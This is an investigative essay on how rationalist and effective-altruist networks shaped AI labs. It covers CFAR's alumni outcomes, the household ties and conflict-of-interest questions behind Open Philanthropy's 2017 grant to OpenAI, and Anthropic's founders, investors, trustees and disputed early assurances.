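Many of these people had not changed careers. A donor could qualify by giving an extra $5,000 to effective charities. The count, which predates Anthropic, also gives little evidence that CFAR supplied much of the labs' staff. The 19 people in the first row were 2% of alumni, and they included staff of organisations such as the career advice group 80,000 Hours and the charity evaluator GiveWell. More alumni may have joined labs, since about half did not answer the survey and the count left out anyone who had joined a lab without much help from CFAR.

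CFAR has said that some alumni worked at OpenAI, but its case studies do not name them. The only lab researcher they profile is Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who had not thought much about AI safety before she attended a forerunner of the CFAR workshops in 2011. That autumn she moved to Boston for her doctorate and looked up some local rationalists she had met at the event, and in 2013 she helped them start a group house. Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark visited the house, and they founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with others. Krakovna met DeepMind's leaders at an FLI conference, which eventually led to her job. Her case is unusually good evidence that a series of social ties led someone to a lab job. However, Krakovna herself guessed only that she would have been less likely to work on AI safety without those ties, and she also needed her doctorate to get the job.

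The survey's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. People who choose to spend four days practising reasoning with others who worry about AI may well be heading for AI safety already. CFAR acknowledged this problem, and its figures suggest that it was serious. Among alumni who were involved with rationalists or effective altruists before their first workshop, 32% met the three tests, compared with 14% of the rest. CFAR also profiled 22 of its most successful alumni, 12 of whom were working on AI safety. All 12 knew about the subject before they came, and it had already been a major focus for eight of them.

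CFAR may mostly have brought forward a decision that some attendees would have made anyway. Jessica Taylor, who became a researcher at MIRI after a workshop in 2015, thought she would probably have ended up there eventually, and put the chance that she wouldn't have at 10% to 50%. Patrick LaVictoire, another MIRI researcher, guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, attributed 5 to 10% of its research output to what his staff had gained from CFAR. These guesses are more informative than a list of alumni with impressive jobs, but all three people belonged to the same circle and liked CFAR enough to appear in its publicity.

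CFAR also estimated that its AI programmes increased impact about 3.3 times as much per participant as ordinary workshops did. I would expect a gap like that even if the programmes taught nothing, because they selected people who were already interested in AI safety.

A better study would have followed applicants who narrowly missed a place. CFAR considered surveying rejected applicants for its 2015 study but decided against it. Keys, who worked for CFAR, explained that a randomised trial would have meant keeping people who wanted to come away for a year. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012.

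The 2015 study also did not show that participants reasoned better. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. Their self-reported use of effective approaches to projects rose by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 67th percentile of the original group. Satisfaction with work rose by 0.36 standard deviations. Income and cognitive biases did not change significantly, but the test of biases was weak because participants showed no significant bias on three of the four measures to begin with.

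### What Salamon thinks went wrong

Around 2020 Salamon changed her mind about how an organisation like CFAR could do any good. By her account in the 2025 appeal, she had been constantly frightened about AI in the years before. At workshops she tried to take an interest in the guests, but she thought the ones most worth attention were those who might do AI safety research, donate, or spread the community's ideas. She had little energy left for people who knew how to make things or did research in unfamiliar ways. She thought other leaders judged people in much the same way, and that this narrowed the alumni community.

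She also thought CFAR had claimed more authority than it deserved and had tried to do something "to" its guests, some of whom came wanting that. She worried that people who practise deferring to teachers about what to do with their minds, because it will supposedly help with AI one day, may later defer to a cult leader. "I speak from experience," she added. Her criticism is mostly about ordinary workshops, not CFAR's handling of complaints against Brent Dill, then a member of the community, or the accounts of psychological harm that others have published.

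The work was also hard on the staff. Many worked more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon now regrets some of the ways they used CFAR's techniques to get colleagues to push themselves harder. Public criticism alarmed her because she thought many staff would lose heart if even a few people said CFAR was doing it wrong. When critics proposed a different plan, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it or prevent such criticism in future, for instance by withholding information about how CFAR worked. Outsiders who tried to judge CFAR in those years may therefore have had less information than they realised.

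People rarely make such admissions about their own organisation without good reason, so these admissions deserve considerable weight. But Salamon was also raising money for a new version of CFAR, and a harsh account of the old one makes the new one look better.

### The workshops since 2025

CFAR stopped running regular workshops after early 2020, though it held four free ones in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, which it advertised as experimental. *New CFAR Workshop Pilot Program* (Kingsley, 2025) describes a short trial at a summer camp in June 2025. CFAR held a full workshop that November, the first since 2022 according to its *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025), and another in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. It then announced one in the Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October (CFAR, 2026).

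The format is the same, and about two-thirds of the classes are old ones. The new material is meant to help guests trust their own judgment. CFAR now describes the event as something like a small convention for people whose hobby is rationality, and Salamon says it no longer exists to recruit for AI safety. She hopes that guests who check things for themselves will make the rationalist community less inclined to "enable AI companies".

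Some people did not want the workshops back. Duncan Sabien, who was CFAR's curriculum director for much of his time there, spoke out strongly against CFAR after an earlier announcement. Some of Salamon's old friends and colleagues had quieter doubts, though she says most of the people she heard from were pleased.

The November workshop lost about $28,400. At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and was trying to raise up to $200,000 for the year ahead. If the new approach can't cover its costs, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one. All the instructors now work very part-time, so that they would not lose their livelihoods if it closed.

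## The shared household behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. Under the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

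The shared household is publicly known because Open Philanthropy reported it in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which explains the grant at length and ends with a two-sentence relationship disclosure. According to the disclosure, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, and they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

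Marantz later reported in The New Yorker that Karnofsky was also employing Christiano's future wife. She and Christiano may not have been a couple in March 2017, in which case there was nothing to disclose. Marantz also describes Daniela Amodei as an OpenAI employee, while the disclosure mentions her only as Dario's sister.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a seat

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, combined with a partnership. It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, above all the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

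Open Philanthropy thought a few companies and labs at the front of AI research would be essential to reducing the danger from AI. They could give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable and shape policy if very powerful AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It believed that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with an important lab to a bet on one line of research.

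When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some in future.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. He expected to argue for basic research, analysis of future policy problems, and research on how to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment).

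Open Philanthropy also counted the social ties as an advantage. It wrote that both organisations were in San Francisco and that "some informal relationships already exist" between their staff, and it expected this to help them communicate. Funders rarely put this in writing, and it is good evidence that personal ties counted in the grant's favour. But Open Philanthropy gave the ties half a sentence and spent several pages on OpenAI's importance, so the ties could have made the proposal more attractive without deciding the outcome.

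### Who took part in the decision

The person who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy remains unnamed. The investigator reviewed the public explanation of the grant but did not write it. OpenAI staff also reviewed it before publication. During the investigation, Open Philanthropy visited OpenAI's office and talked to OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety organisations, and its own technical advisors.

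Amodei and Christiano were two of those advisors. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it consulted them about this grant or turned to others because they worked for the recipient. It relied "in large part" on its advisors' opinions when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates. If it did consult Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI employees helped persuade a funder that OpenAI was one of the two most suitable labs in the world. They may well have been right, since few people would have disputed that ranking in 2017, and Open Philanthropy could check it with the other labs it consulted.

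Open Philanthropy also did not say who gave final approval or whether Karnofsky recused himself. This silence does not prove that he took part, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. But his position as executive director would have made it difficult to keep his interests fully separate from the decision. An investigator on his staff would have known that he was to take the board seat and that his future brother-in-law worked for OpenAI. Even if Karnofsky never discussed the grant with the investigator, a negative recommendation would have been awkward.

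The ties are also not needed to explain why the money went to OpenAI instead of DeepMind. Google owned DeepMind, so a donation was unlikely to get a charity a seat on its board. OpenAI was a nonprofit that accepted donations and had asked for one.

### How much influence $30 million could buy

The grant looked small in 2017 next to the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. That April, the blogger Hoffman (2017) used this to argue against the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if $30 million was only 3% of OpenAI's money, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that within a year, newcomers would look at the list of grants and conclude that people who cared about safety approved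 of OpenAI.

But donors gave OpenAI far less than $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) said it received $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits and discounts worth at least $101.8 million. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* cites tax filings for a similar donation figure. The grant's share of OpenAI's funding depends on which total one uses.

| Total | Amount | Grant's share |
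|---|---|---|
| Pledges announced in 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
| Cash donations, according to OpenAI | $137 million | 22% |
| Donations through 2021, according to tax filings | $133.2 million | 23% |
| Cash plus computing credits and discounts | at least $238.8 million | at most 13% |

The most useful measure of Open Philanthropy's leverage is its share of the cash OpenAI received, because cash pays salaries. In a post about its dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI said that he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore at most a third of what donors other than Musk gave.

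The grant became more important after both sides had agreed to it. Musk withheld funding in late 2017 while he and the other founders argued over control, and another donor covered salaries and operations. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026), from its coverage of the trial between Musk and Altman, quotes Altman saying that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, about half its goal. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, its $10 million was about a fifth of that year's donations. A funder with that share could have made demands, although Open Philanthropy had already promised the money for three years.

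This potential leverage did not last. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, which raised over $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft. When the grant came up for renewal in 2020, losing $10 million a year would have done OpenAI little harm.

Open Philanthropy had not wanted OpenAI to depend on it. It explained in 2017 that an organisation that gets most of its money from one funder may end up answering mainly to that funder, and said it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget. It was relying on Karnofsky's access and ability to persuade. He could not do much alone in a formal vote, as OpenAI's tax filing for 2020 listed eight directors, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

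### The end of routine disclosure

In August 2017, five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing its relationship disclosures, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, leaving a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up. There is no public evidence that the reaction to the OpenAI grant prompted the change.

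Open Philanthropy gave privacy as the reason, saying that its views on what was important to share had evolved and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on its staff and grantees. The concern is reasonable, since a disclosure can make public whom someone lives with or plans to marry, and that person may have had no say in the grant. But outsiders lost their only regular way to check which grants involved friends or relatives, so they can't tell whether the household behind the OpenAI grant was exceptional or just better documented than others.

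Grant investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships internally, and whoever approved a grant had to consider those relationships first. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out grants to people its staff knew, since it thought it would lose some of its best opportunities.

Open Philanthropy was less open about its conflict-of-interest rules than some larger foundations. An EA Forum post, *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, pointed out that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations published their policies, while the writer could find only Open Philanthropy's disclosure policy. A public summary of the full policy later appeared.

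The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, is more detailed. Each investigator keeps a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with her grants, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team may then recommend only telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or asking the investigator to withdraw altogether. The choice depends on how close the relationship is, how much it might bias her, and whether anyone else is qualified to do the review.

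Coefficient Giving now also discourages its staff from joining the boards of organisations it funds, and suggests attending as an observer or giving detailed feedback instead. Directors owe a board loyalty and confidentiality, which can conflict with their duties to a funder. This guidance did not appear in the summary on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025. The funder therefore now advises against the arrangement at the centre of its OpenAI grant, though it still allows board service under certain conditions.

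These rules would have made the 2017 grant easier to defend but might not have been enough. They work best when the person with the conflict is an investigator whose manager can reassign the case, but Karnofsky ran the organisation. The legal team consults the leadership about how to handle conflicts, so when the conflict is the leader's own, the best safeguard would be someone with authority over him, such as the donors or an independent board.

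### Friends funding friends

Some people who depended on Open Philanthropy's money thought it took conflicts of interest too lightly. An employee of an organisation it funded told Marantz that the web of relationships was "an absolute clusterfuck", and that when she once asked about the policy on conflicts, "they just laughed". Her account is anonymous, describes a single conversation, and seems at odds with the written requirement to disclose relationships internally. But people may not take a written rule seriously, and an employee of a grantee has good reason not to complain under her own name.

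Open Philanthropy's best defence is that it published the ties. A funder trying to hide a favour to friends would be unlikely to announce that its director lived with two of the recipient's employees and was about to marry into the family of one of them. Publishing the ties let sceptics like Hoffman judge the grant knowing about them. But it did not make the original judgment any less biased, and the public could object only after the decision had been made.

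Another defence is that few people then understood both advanced AI and its dangers, so Open Philanthropy could not have found many advisors as knowledgeable as Amodei and Christiano without links to a lab. This is a good reason to ask for their technical opinions. It is a weaker reason for Karnofsky to be involved in approving the grant, if he was, and it does not explain why he had to be the one to join the board, since someone outside the household could have consulted the same experts.

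The field was small enough that personal ties also figured in the argument about the grant. One of the grant's defenders in the comments on Hoffman's post began by disclosing that she was friends with the person she considered the strongest link between the two organisations. She suggested more innocent explanations, such as that OpenAI might have been willing to give Open Philanthropy a seat for free and asked for money only so that it could turn down others more easily. She also doubted that OpenAI needed an endorsement, since it had famous founders, plenty of talent and, she believed, enough money.

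Supporters could also point out that a board seat let someone worried about AI oversee a lab that might otherwise have had less supervision. The household may have helped, because Karnofsky could hear from researchers he trusted about problems that management had not brought to the board. It may also have made him reluctant to press hard on matters that affected his housemates' work. Without minutes or testimony from other directors, it is impossible to say which effect mattered more.

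### Whether the grant sped up OpenAI

For people who want AI development to slow down, the most serious charge against the grant is that it helped OpenAI build powerful systems sooner. A commenter on Hoffman's post noted that OpenAI might not actually have the billion dollars it had been pledged, so $30 million could matter a great deal. Hoffman replied that this would make things worse, since Open Philanthropy would then be expanding an organisation he thought was increasing the danger.

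Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune financed the grant, answered the charge in comments on the EA Forum. He said he had gone back through messages from 2016 and discussed the matter with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%." He thought it would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so created its for-profit company and raised money from investors sooner. Or the original donors might have given more. He hoped that by taking part, Open Philanthropy had slowed AI development.

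Moskovitz is surely right that the grant did not create OpenAI, which had already been operating for more than a year. His claim that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the "up to $1B" its founders had promised is harder to accept. Musk stopped giving a few months after the grant, and in 2018 OpenAI missed its fundraising goal by half. Going without the grant would therefore probably have been harder for OpenAI than Moskovitz suggested, though investors might still have provided the money.

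Another participant compared AI research to paying for draws from an urn, where each extra million dollars buys another small chance of the breakthrough that attracts the next investor. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy because he had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI start-up, and had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and some modest progress. If OpenAI could have raised money that easily, the grant made little difference to its speed, but $30 million might have mattered a good deal if it needed an impressive result first. It is unclear from the public evidence which was true of OpenAI in 2018.

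Moskovitz also disputed that OpenAI had sold the seat out of desperation. He remembered Altman's attitude as closer to a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not". He said young companies commonly offer board seats to major backers. If his memory is accurate, it supports the part of Hoffman's argument that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy involved for reasons other than cash, possibly its advice, its reputation or both.

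### Who held the seat later, and the funder's hindsight

Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year after the three-year grant ended. According to Loeber, he resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was starting Anthropic, a competitor to OpenAI, with her brother. Open Philanthropy had disclosed Karnofsky's family tie to the Amodeis in 2017.

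Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to a research centre at Georgetown University, joined the board on 8 September 2021. Loeber speculates that Karnofsky may have endorsed her as his replacement. Open Philanthropy had announced only that Karnofsky would join the board, with no mention of a right to choose his successor, so calling hers "the Open Philanthropy seat" is misleading. She voted to remove Altman in 2023 and left the board soon afterwards.

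In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review after three years to assess whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from AI. It does not appear to have published one. The closest thing to a public answer is a comment by Moskovitz that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. Moskovitz was unsure what more he could legally share, and added that it is hard to prove what any one director changes. There is therefore very little public evidence on whether the $30 million grant achieved its main purpose.

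Karnofsky discussed the grant in a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that OpenAI had helped to speed up and hype AI, and that this was bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also thought it had been valuable to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones. His wife was helping to run a rival company by then, so he had no obvious family reason to praise OpenAI, but he did have a reason to defend his own decision.

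Others became more critical after the board dispute. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, one participant thought the grant had looked great in advance but had probably done more harm than good, though they stressed their uncertainty. Around the same time, people were still asking whether Open Philanthropy had ended up with a stake in OpenAI's for-profit company. Sometime after April 2024, Open Philanthropy added a line to its account of the grant, saying that the grant was not an investment and that it held no equity in OpenAI.

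## Anthropic's founding, early hiring and disputed assurances

Dario and Daniela Amodei planned Anthropic during the pandemic, when the early team met for lunch on the grass in Precita Park, San Francisco. The company recognises seven co-founders. All seven came from OpenAI and are now multibillionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). The investment site inter.capital lists them as the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Some people count Ben Mann as an eighth. He had worked at MIRI and OpenAI and lived at the Archive, and he has the clearest link to a rationalist organisation of anyone in the founding group.

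### How the founders knew each other

In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation that Anthropic published, the founders described how they met. Dario Amodei and Kaplan spent time together in graduate school, and Olah met them both on his first visit to the Bay Area, when he was 19. Olah later had the desk next to Amodei's at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where he also worked with Brown. Kaplan was a physics professor for about six years. Amodei kept showing him what AI models could do until he was persuaded, and Kaplan then helped recruit McCandlish. Clark, then a journalist, tried to interview Amodei in 2015 and left journalism for AI a year later.

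Daniela Amodei came from Stripe, a payments company, where Greg Brockman was her boss for a time. When Brockman was starting OpenAI, she introduced him to her brother, whom she called the smartest person she knew. This is the best-documented referral in Anthropic's early history, and it did not come through rationalists or effective altruists.

Dario Amodei had strong ties to effective altruism. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income. He wrote a guest post for the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and his sister said he had admired GiveWell since about 2007 or 2008. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei advised it and lived with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano.

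| Founder | Ties to other founders before 2021 | Published ties to EA or rationalists before 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Sister; graduate school; Google Brain; OpenAI | Giving pledge; GiveWell; Open Philanthropy; shared house |
| Daniela Amodei | Brother; OpenAI | GiveWell donor; marriage to Karnofsky |
| Tom Brown | Google Brain; OpenAI | Asked for advice on AI safety careers in 2016 |
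| Jack Clark | Met Dario Amodei as a reporter; OpenAI | None in the founders' conversation |
| Jared Kaplan | Graduate school; OpenAI | None in the founders' conversation |
| Sam McCandlish | Recruited with Kaplan's help; OpenAI | None in the founders' conversation |
| Chris Olah | Met Dario Amodei and Kaplan at 19; Google Brain; OpenAI | None in the founders' conversation |

The last four mentioned no ties, but that is weak evidence that they had none, because they were reminiscing on camera for a company that has played down its connection with EA.

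Brown's story suggests that the community could put people off as well as attract them. In 2016 he wanted to help with AI safety but did not think he was good enough at mathematics. Some people he asked said he would need to excel at decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, which was one of MIRI's main interests. Others doubted that powerful AI was coming at all. He spent six months deciding, then wrote to people at OpenAI, who told him an engineer could be useful.

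Olah and Dario Amodei's interest in safety also developed partly at work. While at Google, they helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that connected worries about AI to contemporary machine learning. Olah recalled talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He thought its choice of problems had not aged well but that it had helped make the subject respectable. A paper like this could introduce the subject to colleagues who did not socialize with rationalists.

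### Why these seven left OpenAI together

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, which explains most of the team's makeup. Only the two Amodeis have well-documented earlier ties to EA. Members of the group had worked together on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. They did the scaling work in a safety team that Dario Amodei had started. In 2020 very few people had trained a model as large as GPT-3, so anyone starting a rival lab would have looked for staff at OpenAI.

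But most of OpenAI's employees stayed, so working there together cannot explain why this group left. The founders' views on strategy help explain it. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a 2021 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. He also quotes Dario Amodei, who said the group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling and safety inside a larger organisation and wanted a company devoted to it. Amodei described his concerns with OpenAI to Fortune (2023) in similar terms.

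Trust between colleagues seems to have mattered too. One co-founder said in the filmed conversation that he had not wanted to leave OpenAI. He was unsure whether another AI lab would be good for the world, and he argued for a long time that the group should start a nonprofit that did only safety research. He went along partly because he trusted Dario and Daniela Amodei's judgment. They had worked together for years, and he did not link that trust to EA.

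A better test would compare the people the Amodeis invited with equally skilled colleagues they left out. If the invited group had far more ties to EA, the network would have had an effect beyond that of a shared employer. Nobody appears to have published a list of those invited.

### The first investors

EA and rationalist ties are much more prominent among Anthropic's early investors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invested in the first round, as did Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Karnofsky was by then married to Daniela Amodei. Tallinn has said that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, bought $500 million of non-voting shares later, when the company was well under way. He was correcting the frequent listing of Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, among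 the first-round investors.

In a reply to a critic on LessWrong, Tallinn said Anthropic's founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He had the impression that they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. Tallinn has an interest in giving this account, because critics ask why someone who fears AI would help pay for it, and the account makes his investment look less harmful. But the founders did talk to ordinary investors. In an interview that a16z published, the investor Anjney Midha recalled a call from Amodei and Brown when they were about to start the company. Amodei said they could get by with "like $500", which Midha took to mean $500,000 until Amodei corrected him.

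If Tallinn is right, the network's money had more effect on who influenced Anthropic than on whether the company existed. He also thought it plausible, though he was unsure, that being able to point to investors who cared about safety helped Anthropic attract its first staff.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong contributor in the same network, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn had discussed the signalling problem with Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares around the time he made his own decision, and he invested anyway.

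### The trustees

In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The first five trustees were Christiano, Dario Amodei's former housemate; Zach Robinson, who went on to lead the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported; and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation.

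These ties vary in strength. Robinson led one of the movement's central organisations, while Bahl had worked in global health since before effective altruism existed. One participant in an EA Forum discussion objected to counting her at all, arguing that taking Catholic donors' money does not necessarily make a charity Catholic. He then found that Open Philanthropy had been Evidence Action's main funder for years, and conceded that the link was stronger than he had thought.

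The founders' ties to each other may now matter more than the trustees' ties to EA. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But a company whose only initial members are the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the rationalist blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked like a general good-governance body with no special focus on AI safety.

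### Early recruits and later arrivals

Some early recruits had strong ties to EA. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, was the 67th signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote her doctoral thesis on how ethics should deal with infinities. Evan Hubinger had worked at MIRI before joining. Another employee said he had joined in 2021 because he thought Anthropic was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity.

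Little public evidence shows who referred whom, so it is hard to say how many of these people got their jobs through friends. Askell and Mann had worked with the founders at OpenAI, so Anthropic would have had good reason to hire them even if they had no connection to effective altruism. Hubinger's research experience at MIRI was directly relevant to the job.

Effective altruism's clearest contribution to hiring was to give people a reason to apply. 80,000 Hours, the movement's main career advice organisation, recommended jobs at Anthropic, although one reader noted that it mostly listed roles with some connection to safety. Scarce skills explain the hiring of engineers who could train large models, since any lab would have wanted them, but are a weaker explanation for people who could have had comfortable careers outside AI and chose Anthropic because they thought the stakes were enormous.

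One commentator who kept spreadsheets of people in the field later estimated that about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism, weighted by ability, worked at Anthropic. Another participant in the discussion doubted the estimate, especially if it included non-technical staff. The weighting is one person's judgment, and even an accurate figure would not mean that most of Anthropic's staff are effective altruists.

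Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and works there on safety policy. His wife and brother-in-law ran the company, but he was one of the most experienced people in the field, so Anthropic might have wanted him even without those ties. Anthropic does not appear to have published how it chose him or who supervises his work, so outsiders know less about his hiring than they did about the 2017 grant.

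A colleague followed him later that year. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help to design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and had led a team there studying how soon AI might transform the world and how dangerous that might be. He let both organisations' communications staff see the post before he published it, but said he was speaking only for himself.

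### "Not the expert on effective altruism"

In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei about Anthropic's connection with effective altruism. "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," she replied, adding that she did not identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated. Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Wired reported these remarks alongside Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky and Askell's former marriage to William MacAskill, a founder of the movement.

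An EA Forum post accused Anthropic of not being candid. Its author listed Dario Amodei's and Askell's giving pledges, the 2017 household, the investors, the trustees and the co-founders' reported promise to give away 80% of their shares. The author did not think Daniela Amodei had to call herself an effective altruist, but thought she could have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by the movement's principles. The evasiveness made the author less willing to trust the company to be honest when more was at stake.

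The replies were divided. One defender said that Amodei and Askell were distinguishing between belonging to a social community and wanting to do good, and that signing a pledge more than ten years earlier did not make someone a member. Another early signatory had since rejected effective altruism entirely. Others pointed out that being married to an expert does not make a person one, and that two short quotations in a magazine are weak evidence of a communications strategy.

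Critics replied that Amodei knew much more than she implied. One quoted the website for her 2017 wedding, where the couple said they were excited about effective altruism. Several people thought it was unfair to use a wedding page against somebody, while another argued that an AI executive's view of the movement is of public interest.

The most informative reply came from an Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. They thought Anthropic was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, though much less so than actual EA organisations, and said the quotations alone gave a misleading picture. They added that many of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are effective altruists.

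Amodei's remarks may have accurately described how she saw herself. Askell's remark was about the organisation, and it is harder to reconcile with the fact that Anthropic's trustees then included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic would have been misled. In a later interview Amodei gave a better answer, comparing herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party. Some forum readers welcomed the change, and others thought ridicule had forced it.

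Anthropic had an obvious reason to distance itself from effective altruism, because Bankman-Fried's fraud had damaged the movement's reputation. The label still attracts hostility. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected that the share sale had enriched staff who were openly effective altruists, were "hiding in plain sight", or were at least curious about the movement. These categories are so broad that they could include almost anyone who works on AI safety, and nobody could prove that they did not belong.

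### What people thought Anthropic had promised

The dispute over Anthropic's plans is more serious than the argument over EA, which was about how the company described its past. Many rationalists and effective altruists supported Anthropic because they believed it would study the most capable AI models without speeding up the race to build them. Several people traced this belief to private conversations with Dario Amodei.

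| Person | Position | What they understood |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Investor and non-voting board observer | Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" |
| Gwern | Pseudonymous writer who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 | Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier but release only second-best ones |
| Nishad Singh | Former executive at FTX, an investor | The same as Moskovitz, according to a critic of Anthropic |
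| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic researcher, recalling his view before he joined | Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models, with no rule against advancing the state of the art |
| Several other employees | Talking to a critic at a social event | Staying behind may have been a priority for a time but was never an explicit commitment |

Moskovitz and Gwern are the critics' strongest witnesses, because they are very different people who each spoke to Amodei directly and came away with similar impressions. Singh's account is weaker because it is second-hand and Singh is campaigning against the company. None of the three has produced a message or note, written at the time, in which Amodei made the promise. Moskovitz's comment has since been taken down, although one LessWrong user said they had read it before then.

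Hubinger's testimony supports the opposite view. He formed his view while trying to work out Anthropic's strategy, but he was an employee by the time he shared it. Another person, closely involved in the community since before Anthropic existed, said they had basically never heard of the supposed commitment until 2024. If Anthropic had a policy, whether people knew about it seems to have depended on whom they talked to.

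Amodei's public statements were similar but less definite. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that Anthropic should not race ahead, build models much bigger than everyone else's or whip up excitement about them. He said it should build what it needed for safety research, reasonably close to the state of the art. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had prioritized safety research over releasing it. The company said it was now releasing Claude because the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. A reader could reasonably infer that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind its rivals, but neither statement included a promise that it always would.

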